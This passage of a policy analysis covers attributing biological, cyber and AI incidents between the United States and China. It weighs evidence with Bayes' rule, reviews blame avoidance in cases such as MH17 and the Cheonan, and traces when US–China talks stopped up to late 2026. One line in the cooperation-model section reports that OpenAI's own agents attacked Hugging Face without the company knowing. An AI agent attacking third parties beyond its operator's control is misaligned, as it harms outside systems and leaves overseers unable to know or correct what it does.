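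The larger difficulty is that the developer has to switch the watermark on, and someone running a downloaded model can leave it out, so finding no mark proves almost nothing. If a mark is found, it could in principle lead to a customer's account, provided the developer gave each customer a different key. In the study, checking with the wrong key almost never produced a match. *Securing the Language of Life* (2025) proposes marks that pass from AI-written DNA into the proteins that cells make from it.

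An American developer would still have trouble convincing China. It could ask Beijing to trust a test the developer ran itself, or it could hand over the key, but anyone with the key could write new DNA carrying the same mark and make the developer look responsible for it. The owner of a fingerprinted model has a similar problem.

### Records at DNA companies and AI developers

Most laboratories order DNA from companies that make it. These companies can compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences, check who their customers are and keep records. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) notes that screening needed strengthening to keep up with AI-redesigned variants. For tracing, the records may matter more than the screening, because a company that failed to recognise a dangerous order would still have the sequence, the customer's name and the delivery address.

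*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that tracing gets harder when people do not record their design decisions, when an order passes through several intermediaries, or when the work crosses borders. If a designer in one country used a model from a second, ordered DNA from a third and had it delivered to a fourth, each government would hold part of the evidence and could refuse to share it.

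AI developers may also have records, including the designer's conversations with the model. As in hacking cases, though, a developer may have no records if the designer downloaded the model, and a Chinese company might need official approval to share any with American investigators.

Provatas and colleagues mention a proposal by the scientists David Baker and George Church to store synthetic gene sequences in repositories that investigators would search only in emergencies. This is promising for two governments that distrust each other, because investigators could find out, without opening every customer's file, whether anyone had ordered a particular sequence. A match would be strong evidence about who ordered the DNA, but the lack of one would be weak evidence because a state laboratory could make its own.

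### Why shared evidence may not produce agreement

Suppose investigators do everything right and give both governments the same evidence. Two reasonable people can still disagree afterwards, because they started with different beliefs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this easy to see:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

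In an example with invented numbers, an American official thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a certain laboratory caused an outbreak, and a Chinese official thinks there is a 5 per cent chance. Both then see evidence that is four times as likely if the laboratory was responsible as if it was not.

| | American official | Chinese official |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 60% (odds of 3 to 2) | 5% (1 to 19) |
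| Evidence 4 times likelier | 86% (6 to 1) | 17% (4 to 19) |
| Evidence 171 times likelier | 99.6% (about 257 to 1) | 90% (9 to 1) |

Both officials have responded correctly to the evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 55 percentage points to nearly 70. The American is now ready to accuse someone, while the Chinese official still thinks the laboratory is probably innocent. Raising the Chinese official's estimate of the laboratory's guilt to 90 per cent takes evidence about 170 times likelier if the laboratory was responsible than if it was not.

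Attribution software might not be enough. Suppose it names this laboratory 82 per cent of the time when the laboratory is responsible, and 1 per cent of the time when it is not. That result is then 82 times more likely if the laboratory is responsible, which would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 81 per cent. Nobody knows the real false-positive rate for a pathogen, and it could easily be higher.

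Several weaker findings can together provide strong evidence. Four independent findings, each four times as likely if the laboratory was responsible as if it was not, combine to a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256. That would raise the sceptic's probability that the laboratory was responsible to 93 per cent. Four analyses of one sample by the same agency would count for much less, because they would not be independent.

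The calculation also assumes that both officials believe the evidence is genuine. If the sceptic thinks there is a one in ten chance that the accuser would have produced it whatever the truth, the evidence can multiply the sceptic's odds by at most ten, however impressive the test. That would raise the sceptic's probability to only about 34 per cent. To get past 90 per cent, the sceptic would have to put the chance of fabrication below roughly one in 170, which would require a lot of trust in a rival's intelligence service.

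Better laboratory work by the accuser cannot solve this problem, but evidence from other sources can. In the Sverdlovsk case, the wind records came from an American archive, but the autopsy notes came from Russian pathologists and the gravestones were in a Russian cemetery.

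## Why accused governments reject investigators' findings

Soviet officials almost certainly knew what had happened at Sverdlovsk, so better evidence would not have changed their public account. A government's response to an accusation depends on what it stands to lose as well as what it believes. Much of that response is blame avoidance, or acting to limit responsibility for harm, such as by refusing access or disputing a finding.

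In the four cases below, investigators held a government or its forces responsible for killing people:

| Case | Who investigated | Their task | Whom they blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The US Navy, and separately the UN's civil aviation agency | Establish what happened | The American crew made errors; the Navy also blamed Iran |
| The *Cheonan*, 2010 | 50 South Koreans and 24 foreign experts | Find out why the ship sank | North Korea |
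| Flight MH17, 2014 | Police and prosecutors from five countries, including Ukraine | Identify the culprits and gather evidence for a trial | Separatist leaders, using a Russian army missile system |
| Chemical attacks in Syria, 2015–2017 | A joint body of the UN and the chemical weapons watchdog | Identify those responsible | The Syrian government and Islamic State |

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Washington admitted the same day that its ship had fired, but its first explanation was wrong. Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior military officer, announced that the airliner had been outside its air corridor and descending. The ship's own recordings showed that the airliner had been climbing normally, according to AeroXplorer's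 *Remembering Iran Air Flight 655*.

The Navy then investigated itself. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, approved its findings on 19 August, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He conceded that the crew had made mistakes but denied that these came from "culpability or negligence" (Los Angeles Times, *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*). The Navy also partly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly so close to a battle. John Buche, a State Department official who worked on the case, told ADST (2014), which records American diplomats' memories, that the government was "in full damage-control mode".

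Iran said the attack was intentional and wanted the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, to condemn the United States. ICAO's investigators found that the *Vincennes* had been inside Iranian waters, a fact Washington had not admitted and Crowe acknowledged only in 1992. But ICAO's governing Council only deplored the shooting and attributed it to errors in identifying the aircraft. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, in 1989.

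The United States and Iran settled in 1996. Washington expressed deep regret and agreed to pay 131.8 million dollars, including 61.8 million for the families of the 248 Iranians who had died, or about 249,000 dollars per victim. It did not admit legal liability, and each government could keep its own version of events. The families had waited almost eight years for the money. The settlement was possible partly because nobody disputed who had fired the missiles.

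### The *Cheonan*

The *Cheonan*, a South Korean warship, sank after an explosion on 26 March 2010, killing 46 sailors. South Korea invited experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden to join its inquiry. Foreigners made up about a third of the team, according to the membership given in the Joint Civilian-Military Investigation Group's *Investigation Result on the Sinking of ROKS "Cheonan"* (2010).

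On 20 May the team blamed a North Korean torpedo. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the team had recovered parts from the seabed and said they perfectly matched a design in North Korea's export brochures. North Korea denied responsibility and threatened "full-scale war" if other countries imposed new sanctions. It also asked to send its own inspectors to examine the evidence, but South Korea refused. The refusal was understandable so soon after 46 South Korean sailors had died, but it let North Korea complain that South Korea was hiding something.

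Sweden, the most neutral of the foreign participants, helped establish the cause of the sinking. But the intelligence that North Korean submarines had left port a few days earlier came from a separate task force of South Korea, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, which did not include Sweden. The physical evidence about who made the torpedo therefore had broader backing than the evidence about who fired it, and headlines about an "international investigation" obscured this difference.

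Some academics doubted the physical evidence too. *Rush to Judgment*, an article in an Asian studies journal, argued that the report's main findings were inconsistent. Critics thought the explosion should have burned off a handwritten mark in blue ink on the torpedo. A UN Command team drawn from nine nations nevertheless found "clear and convincing evidence" for the official account (United Nations 2010). North Korea denied any involvement in the sinking, but its denial did not explain the torpedo.

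In July, China and Russia had still not endorsed the finding that North Korea sank the Cheonan, which made it harder for Seoul and Washington to get tougher sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *Final report on Cheonan sinking due this month* (2010). Russia sent its own experts but never published their conclusions. On 9 July the UN Security Council condemned the attack, expressed concern about the investigators' findings, and noted North Korea's denial. It did not name a culprit, so North Korea avoided the Council's formal blame without having to disprove the findings.

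### Flight MH17

A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people, 196 of them Dutch. Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army there. Three weeks later, several of the countries concerned set up a Joint Investigation Team to find out who was responsible and collect evidence for a prosecution. Its members were the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine.

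Ukraine's membership was awkward because its army was fighting in the area and had missiles of the same general type. But the team worked on Ukrainian territory and needed Ukrainian help, so leaving Ukraine out would have been impractical. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service, the other members constantly checked the evidence, and Dutch and Australian investigators stayed in Ukraine until February 2022. These were reasonable safeguards, but Russia had no reason to be reassured by them because it was not a member of the team.

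The investigators concluded that a Buk missile had hit MH17. The launcher belonged to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade and had gone back to Russia with one missile missing. The five countries chose to hold the trial in the Netherlands because Russia blocked a UN tribunal in 2015 (DutchNews, *Suspects for the MH17 plane crash can be prosecuted in the Netherlands*, 2017). In November 2022 a court in The Hague convicted three men in their absence and sentenced them to life imprisonment. It acquitted a fourth, Oleg Pulatov, the only defendant with lawyers in court. The acquittal suggests the judges were willing to test the prosecution's case. Moscow called the ruling "scandalous" and refused to extradite its citizens (The Moscow Times, 2025).

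Two international bodies then ruled against the Russian state itself:

- On 12 May 2025 the ICAO Council found that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft. Its written decision of 30 June ordered Russia to negotiate reparations with Australia and the Netherlands, as the Kingdom of the Netherlands (2025) noted in a diplomatic statement.
- On 9 July the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the victims' deaths. The European Court of Human Rights' *Q&A* (2025) adds that Russia had obstructed the inquiry and disclosed "inaccurate and fabricated information".

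The Kremlin's spokesman said Moscow would ignore the European court. Russia had taken part in that case until March 2022 and then stopped answering. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports that Russia left the ICAO case in 2024, complaining that ICAO had refused to hold an independent investigation and that most Council members were biased.

Russia did not reject every forum, however, and in September 2025 it appealed against ICAO's decision on MH17 to the ICJ, which had dismissed most of Ukraine's claims in a different case the year before. According to TASS's *Russia challenges ICAO's findings on MH17 crash in UN Court of Justice*, its foreign ministry called the Netherlands an "interested party" and said the facts came mostly from another interested party, Ukraine. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law, Russia also argued that the aviation convention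 does not apply during armed conflict, a defence that would work even if Russia had supplied the missile.

Some of the procedural complaints deserve an answer. Maria Zakharova, a Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman, pointed out that ICAO's Council consists of government representatives, not independent judges (TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*). The Netherlands, which brought the case, also relied on reports it had helped to write. Foysal (2025) expects the ICJ to re-examine both the facts and the law, which it has never done in such an appeal (*The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*). But Russia has changed its account several times. In 2014 its defence ministry suggested a Ukrainian fighter jet had been near the airliner, and it later blamed a Ukrainian Buk.

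Zakharova said in November 2026 that the ICAO decision was frozen and the appeal had reached the merits stage (ПРАЙМ, *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17*, 2026). More than 12 years after the MH17 crash, Russia has not accepted responsibility or paid reparations.

### The inquiry that Russia closed in Syria

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a joint body of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the ban on such weapons. Its task was to identify those behind chemical attacks in Syria "to the greatest extent feasible", according to UN News. Russia, the Syrian government's main ally, voted for it.

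In 2016 the investigators blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for one mustard gas attack, according to EA WorldView's *Joint Investigative Mission likely to blame Assad regime for deadly April 2017*. The Council still renewed their mandate for a year, so blaming Syria was not enough on its own to make its ally close the inquiry.

On 4 April 2017, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed almost 100 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days later, long before investigators reached a conclusion. A finding against Syria would then also support the American decision to attack, which gave Russia another reason to resist such a finding.

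Russia vetoed the inquiry's next renewal on 24 October, two days before the Council received the investigators' report blaming Syria (Arms Control Association, *Panel Cites Syrian Regime in Sarin Attack*). According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Russia's representative asked why the Council should "put the cart before the horse" by voting before reading the report. He said Russia would accept clear evidence of guilt. Human Rights Watch (2017) accused Russia of making the inquiry's work conditional on its findings.

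Russia had some good grounds for criticizing the report. The investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, because of the danger, and had not taken samples at the air base. But they had found that the sarin was probably made with a chemical from Syria's own stockpile, and there was much weaker evidence for Russia's claim that rebels had staged the attack.

Russia did not change its vote after reading the report. On 16 November it vetoed an American draft that would have extended the mandate for a year. Bolivia also voted against, while China and Egypt abstained (UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons* (2017)). The next day Russia vetoed a short extension that Japan had proposed, and the inquiry ended. The other members of the OPCW later gave the organisation the power to assign blame itself, in a vote where no country had a veto. In 2020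 the OPCW's new investigators held the Syrian air force responsible for further attacks.

Russia was able to close the inquiry on Syria's behalf, though Russia itself was not accused. If Syria had lacked a powerful ally, its objections might have mattered much less.

### How officials avoid blame

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. He described several ways politicians avoid blame, including passing the decision to somebody else, finding a scapegoat and redefining the issue.

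Christopher Hood, a British scholar of government, developed the idea in *The Blame Game* (2011). He divided blame into two parts: a harm that people think was avoidable, and a belief that a particular person or organisation was responsible for it. Officials can dispute either part. Carlucci accepted that the Navy had shot down the airliner but denied that it had been negligent. North Korea agreed that the sinking was terrible but denied any involvement.

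Hood also distinguished three kinds of strategy, and governments could use all of them after an AI incident:

- *Presentation* means changing how people see the harm, for instance with excuses, a rival explanation or attacks on the investigators.
- *Agency* means arranging for someone else to hold the responsibility. A government can leave risky work to a contractor and then say that a private company did it.
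- *Policy* means choosing rules that make blame less likely. A government worried about inspections can simply decline to agree to any.

Both scholars were writing mainly about domestic politics. Chinese and American officials do not need votes from each other's citizens, so foreign blame may matter less to them than Weaver's argument suggests. It matters more when it brings sanctions or lawsuits, or when people at home hear about it.

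### The cost of backing down

James Fearon, an American political scientist, argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that leaders who make a public threat and then back down lose standing with their own citizens, which scholars call an audience cost. Michael Tomz tested the idea with survey experiments in 2007 and found that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to act and did not than of one who stayed out of the crisis.

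The same reasoning probably applies to accusations and denials, and may partly explain why politicians in Washington and Beijing stuck to their answers about COVID-19. A month after the Iran Air shootdown, George H. W. Bush, then vice president, said he would never apologise for the United States, whatever the facts were, and he won the presidential election that November.

China's leaders do not face competitive elections, but public opinion still constrains them. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe reported survey experiments in which Chinese citizens disapproved of inaction after an explicit threat of force but approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government never carried out. Chinese officials may therefore find it easier to back down after saying that Washington "will bear the consequences"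 than after promising a specific punishment.

Other researchers think the effect is small. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that leaders rarely make threats they cannot back out of, and that the public cares more about the outcome than about consistency. Nobody has tested whether people punish leaders for withdrawing an accusation about a computer intrusion. Trump has reversed himself on many subjects without losing his supporters, so he might find it easier than most leaders to withdraw an accusation.

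### Why an innocent government might refuse access

Investigators looking into one incident usually see unrelated information too. Suppose an American hospital group was hacked and asked to examine a Shanghai laboratory's servers. Even if the laboratory was not involved, its servers could contain military contracts, unreleased models and a list of software flaws that Chinese intelligence wants to keep. Beijing would have good reason to refuse, and Washington would also refuse if Chinese investigators asked to examine OpenAI's servers, let alone the NSA's.

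Such fears have some historical basis. UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, and in 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq also wanted to hide its military weakness. It had destroyed its stocks of chemical and biological weapons, but it obstructed inspectors for years. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering this weakness than about how the United States would respond. By hiding that the weapons no longer existed, he helped bring about the US-led invasion that removed him from power.

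A refusal is weak evidence of guilt. China may have refused a second WHO study in 2021 because it knew of a laboratory accident, but it may also have refused without knowing of one, or because it objected on principle to foreigners searching its laboratories.

### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a government deciding whether to cooperate thinks that it is guilty with probability *g*. It may be unsure because a company can lose control of an agent without telling the authorities. At first, OpenAI did not know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the US government is unlikely to have known either.

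If the government cooperates, investigators either clear it, which is worth *E*, or expose it, which costs *C*. If it refuses, it pays *R*, for example in lost trust or sanctions. It cooperates if

(1 − *g*)*E* − *gC* > −*R*

which is the same as

*g* < (*E* + *R*) / (*E* + *C*)

The units are arbitrary, and all the numbers below are invented:

| Situation | *E* | *C* | *R* | Cooperates if *g* is below |
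|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Exposure costs less | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Refusal costs more | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Both changes | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Refusal costs nothing | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Nobody will believe the clearance | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

At the starting point, a government that sees a 30 per cent chance that it is guilty refuses to cooperate, although it is probably innocent. Making exposure less damaging has the same effect here as making refusal more damaging, and a government facing both changes cooperates unless it is certain that it is guilty. The American payment to Iran is an example of a lower *C*, because Washington could settle without accepting liability.

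Exposing unrelated secrets to investigators would harm the government by an amount *S* whether or not it is guilty, so the threshold becomes (*E* + *R* − *S*) / (*E* + *C*). With the starting numbers and *S* = 2, the government cooperates only if *g* is below about 0.08. With *S* = 3, it refuses even when it is sure of its innocence, as Beijing might in the Shanghai example.

Mistrust of the investigators has a similar effect. A government that knows it is innocent may still fear that they will blame it, and at the starting numbers it refuses if it thinks the chance of that is more than one in four. So *g* is better understood as the chance that the investigators will find against the government, rightly or wrongly. If Russian officials sincerely thought the MH17 team was biased, they would have expected it to blame Russia whatever the evidence showed.

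### Where the model fails

How much a government loses by refusing (*R*) depends on other governments. North Korea's *R* was close to zero in 2010 because China and Russia had not accepted the finding, and North Korea was already about as isolated from other countries as it could be. *R* could easily be that low after an AI incident too. If Washington blamed Beijing and only American allies agreed, China's friends would treat a refusal as normal. *R* can even be negative if citizens applaud their government for standing up to foreign bullying. At *R* = −2, with the other numbers at their starting values, the government never cooperates.

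A government also has more than two options. The United States investigated its own ship and later paid without admitting liability. Russia, according to the European Court of Human Rights, supplied false information while claiming to help. It also took part in two cases and then left, so it could learn the other side's arguments before deciding to stop. Partial cooperation like this may be more common than outright refusal, and the formula doesn't account for it.

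The formula treats the government as one person, but the people who decide often do not face the consequences. A general whose unit caused an incident could go to prison if investigators exposed it, while the foreign ministry would have to deal with the effects of rejecting their findings. If the general controls the evidence, his *C* matters more than the country's. The Soviet secret police, for example, took the Sverdlovsk hospital records and did not have to consider whether honesty would have helped the country's diplomats.

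How much a refusal harms a government also depends on what others infer from it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a government is guilty, and that 95 per cent of guilty governments and 60 per cent of innocent ones would refuse access. A refusal raises the observer's estimate to only about 40 per cent. If just 10 per cent of innocent governments refused, it would raise the estimate to about 80 per cent. Refusing does little harm partly because so many innocent governments do it. If the United States and China routinely opened their records after minor incidents, a refusal after a serious one would look much worse, even without any formal penalty.

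## When accusations have stopped US–China talks, and when they have not

A government that rejects an accusation can refuse access to investigators and even stop talking to the other side. China halted talks with the United States in 1999, 2014, 2022 and 2024, and the United States postponed an important visit to Beijing in 2023. In three of these disputes the two governments disagreed about what had happened or why. The other two were about Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, and nobody disputed the facts.

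### The embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. President Bill Clinton apologised. US officials said they had meant to destroy the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away.

George Tenet, the CIA's director, explained the mistake to Congress in July. His officers had the right street address for the arms agency but used an unreliable method to find it on a map and picked the wrong building. The map showed the embassy at its old site, as did the databases meant to prevent such an attack. The arms agency was the only target the CIA proposed in the war.

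Chinese officials told the American envoy who delivered this account that they found it unconvincing. Their doubts were understandable, since American diplomats had visited the new embassy, and few people in Beijing thought the CIA could be so careless. In October a British and a Danish newspaper reported that NATO had bombed the embassy on purpose because it was relaying Yugoslav army signals. The American and British governments denied this, and a New York Times investigation found no evidence that the bombing was deliberate. It was probably an accident, but China has never publicly accepted that.

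On 10 May, weeks before the Americans gave a full explanation, China halted high-level military contacts, arms control consultations, and a human rights dialogue. Negotiations over its entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) also stalled. Beijing first resumed the talks it wanted most. The WTO negotiations restarted after Clinton met President Jiang Zemin in September, and the two governments signed a deal in November. Military talks resumed in January 2000, arms control talks that July, and the human rights dialogue only in October 2001.

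In 1999 Washington agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of those killed in the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and another $28 million for the building. China agreed to pay about $2.9 million for the damage protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings. As in the Iran Air 655 case, the two governments agreed on payments without agreeing on what had happened.

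### Five officers and a new hotline

On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking into American companies and a trade union. The United States had never before charged serving officials of a foreign state with this kind of hacking. China called the charges fabricated and the same day suspended a joint working group on cyber issues that was less than a year old.

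China stopped very little else. The two governments held their main annual dialogue in Beijing that July, and the Chinese navy joined US-led exercises off Hawaii for the first time.

The working group never met again. In 2015 Washington discovered that hackers had stolen the records of more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which handles background checks on government staff. American newspapers reported in late August that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking. Xi was due in Washington in September, and he sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, ahead to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents announced that:

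- neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its companies
- each would respond promptly to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity
- ministers would meet twice a year to review how well this was working
- officials could use a hotline if a request ran into trouble

Ministers discussed the theft of the personnel records at the first meeting, in December. Xinhua then reported that Chinese investigators had found that criminals, not the state, were responsible. Few American officials seem to have believed this, but ministers met twice more in 2016. So the two governments could keep talking while disagreeing about state direction, the most contentious of the four attribution questions.

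The agreement's effect is harder to judge. The American security company FireEye found that Chinese break-ins had fallen sharply, but that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The indictments and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces may have contributed. Under Trump, a new law enforcement dialogue replaced the ministerial meetings. It met once, in 2017, and then lapsed without anyone announcing a suspension.

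### Taiwan and a balloon

Two days after Nancy Pelosi left Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled or suspended eight exchanges. It cancelled talks between regional military commanders, talks on defence policy, and meetings on safety at sea. It suspended climate talks and cooperation on returning illegal migrants, criminal cases, cross-border crime and drugs. Most of these exchanges mattered more to Washington than to Beijing, and none involved trade.

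The balloon dispute began in February 2023, when Americans saw a large Chinese balloon over Montana. The US government said it was spying, and the Chinese government said it was a civilian weather airship that had blown off course. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, postponed a visit to Beijing hours before he was due to leave. The US Air Force shot the balloon down the next day, and China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary. In June the Pentagon said the balloon had not collected intelligence while crossing the country, so it had done less harm than many Americans had feared, even if it was not a weather airship.

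On 17 July 2024 China announced that it had halted consultations on arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two sides had held only one round, in November 2023. Four months after the halt, Biden and Xi still agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

| Trigger | Who stopped what | For how long | What restored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bombing of the embassy in Belgrade, May 1999 | China: military contacts, arms control consultations, human rights dialogue | About 8, 14 and 29 months | US apology and payments; a Clinton–Jiang meeting; for human rights, talks with the next US administration |
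| US charges against five officers, May 2014 | China: cyber working group | Never resumed; a replacement after 16 months | Threat of sanctions before Xi's state visit |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | China: eight exchanges | From about 3 months (climate) to 25 months (regional commanders) | Biden–Xi summits in November 2022 and November 2023 |
| Chinese balloon, February 2023 | US: Blinken's visit; China: a call between defence chiefs | Four and a half months for the visit | Meetings between senior officials in other countries |
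| US arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | China: arms control consultations | No announced resumption by early December 2026 | Nothing so far |

Talks sometimes resumed only in part. American and Chinese regional commanders spoke in September 2024, but command-level talks then froze for another two years, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Those talks restarted when General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait, met Admiral Samuel Paparo in Canada in September 2026.

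### Accusations and meetings in autumn 2026

The two governments had plenty to quarrel about in the autumn of 2026, but neither announced a suspension of their talks.

| Period | Accusations and restrictions | Meetings and concessions |
|---|---|---|
| September | 8th: US agencies accuse Chinese firms of distillation | By the 21st: AI talks. 23rd–25th: Xi in Washington; the two sides agree on the incident channel |
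| October | 21st and 29th: Microsoft and CrowdStrike link ARTEX attacks to Chinese groups | Preparations for the next summit |
| 1–15 November | 12th: Bessent says the French refrigeration attacks used a Chinese model. 13th: FBI alert on ARTEX | 2nd–3rd: military talks on crisis communications. 13th: first meeting of a new Board of Trade |
| 16–30 November | 16th: US chip rule. 17th: China threatens countermeasures | 18th–20th: talks on safety at sea. 19th: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. 24th: China extends a pause on export curbs |

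Bessent has often both accused China and taken part in talks with it. On the day of the distillation advisory he told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," the Associated Press reported. Within two weeks he was chairing AI talks with He Lifeng that China Daily called "candid, in-depth and constructive". In his CNBC interview the day after the Shenzhen summit, he blamed Chinese models for every AI attack but also said that the relationship between the two countries mattered most and that he did not want to cut ties, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*.

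Some of these events hardly tested the talks. The FBI's alert on ARTEX blamed no government, so Beijing had little to protest about. Microsoft and CrowdStrike are companies, so Beijing could answer their accusations with a routine denial. The distillation advisory was a more serious test because three government agencies issued it and suggested that Beijing probably knew what the firms were doing.

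The chip rule probably hurt China more than any of the accusations did. It requires suppliers to get licences to ship advanced American chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Data centres outside China that rent such chips to Chinese companies also need licences, and existing ones have 90 days to get them, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would be rented abroad.

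China's commerce ministry said that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. Its spokesperson called for consultation and threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The threat was conditional, so Beijing could wait without appearing to back down. Weiss and Dafoe found that Chinese citizens tolerate this sort of bluster.

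On 24 November China extended the pause on its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* pointed out that China could have retaliated by letting the pause expire three days later. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told the newspaper that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce, while retaining a "re-escalation switch".

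The military talks also grew. The Korea Times reported that the two armed forces were still negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, although disagreements within the US administration had slowed progress.

### The Nvidia affair

Nvidia, an American company, makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI. In early November the New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusation "groundless" and "a smear", according to The Straits Times.

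The woman, Alice Huang, is not related to him. She became managing director of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, in 2023. CBS News' *Timeline of a scandal* reports that the company bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and servers. US officials have investigated whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China in breach of American export rules. Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing.

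Huang resigned on 12 November, a week before the Shenzhen summit, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied for him. On 1 December he answered questions from members of Congress for nearly 12 hours behind closed doors. He said he did not believe the relationship had harmed national security, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, said Huang had acknowledged that some American chips were diverted to China, but CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* reports that he acknowledged seeing reports of smuggling and did not deny them.

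Trump played down the allegation instead of using it, though it could easily have damaged the summit because it involved espionage, sex and the most valuable technology in the dispute. He suggested that people took every attractive Chinese woman for a spy, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. He told reporters he had not raised the allegation with Xi, and Bessent said it had not come up in his conversations with the Chinese, Mint reported.

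The affair still had indirect effects. The chip rule came four days after Huang's resignation, when the Commerce Department was under attack for letting chips reach China. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* attributed the rule to domestic pressure and rivalry between departments. With this explanation, Beijing could be angry with the bureaucracy while embracing the president. The explanation was also convenient, because the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council had directed the drafting.

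### Why some disputes stopped talks

Sovereignty is the most obvious explanation for why some disputes stopped talks and others did not. A bomb on an embassy, a balloon over Montana and American support for Taiwan all involved a country's territory or its claim to territory, while a complaint about chatbot accounts did not. Three other explanations are that accusers had named individual officials, that no truce was in place for the leaders to protect, and that the government stopping the talks did not need them much.

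Three episodes that did not stop talks, in July 2021, March 2024 and the autumn of 2026, help to test these explanations. In July 2021 the United States and its allies blamed China's Ministry of State Security for hacking, including attacks on Microsoft's email software, and US prosecutors announced charges against three of the ministry's officers. A senior American diplomat visited China a week later. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged seven Chinese hackers, whom they linked to the same ministry. Biden and Xi spoke by telephone eight days later, and the AI talks in Geneva went ahead in May.

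| Episode | Touched territory? | Officials named? | Leaders protecting a truce? | Talks stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Indictments, 2014 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Email hacking, 2021 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pelosi, 2022 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Balloon, 2023 | Yes | No | Tentatively | Yes |
| Hacking charges, March 2024 | No | Hackers linked to a ministry | Yes | No |
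| Arms sales, July 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Autumn 2026 | No | No | Yes | No |

The territorial explanation fits seven of the eight episodes. The exception is 2014, when China stopped only one small group. The explanation works only if it is limited to territory rather than sovereignty in general. The Chinese commerce ministry also promised to defend China's "sovereignty" against the chip rule, and if every dispute counts as one about sovereignty, sovereignty can't explain why only some disputes stopped talks.

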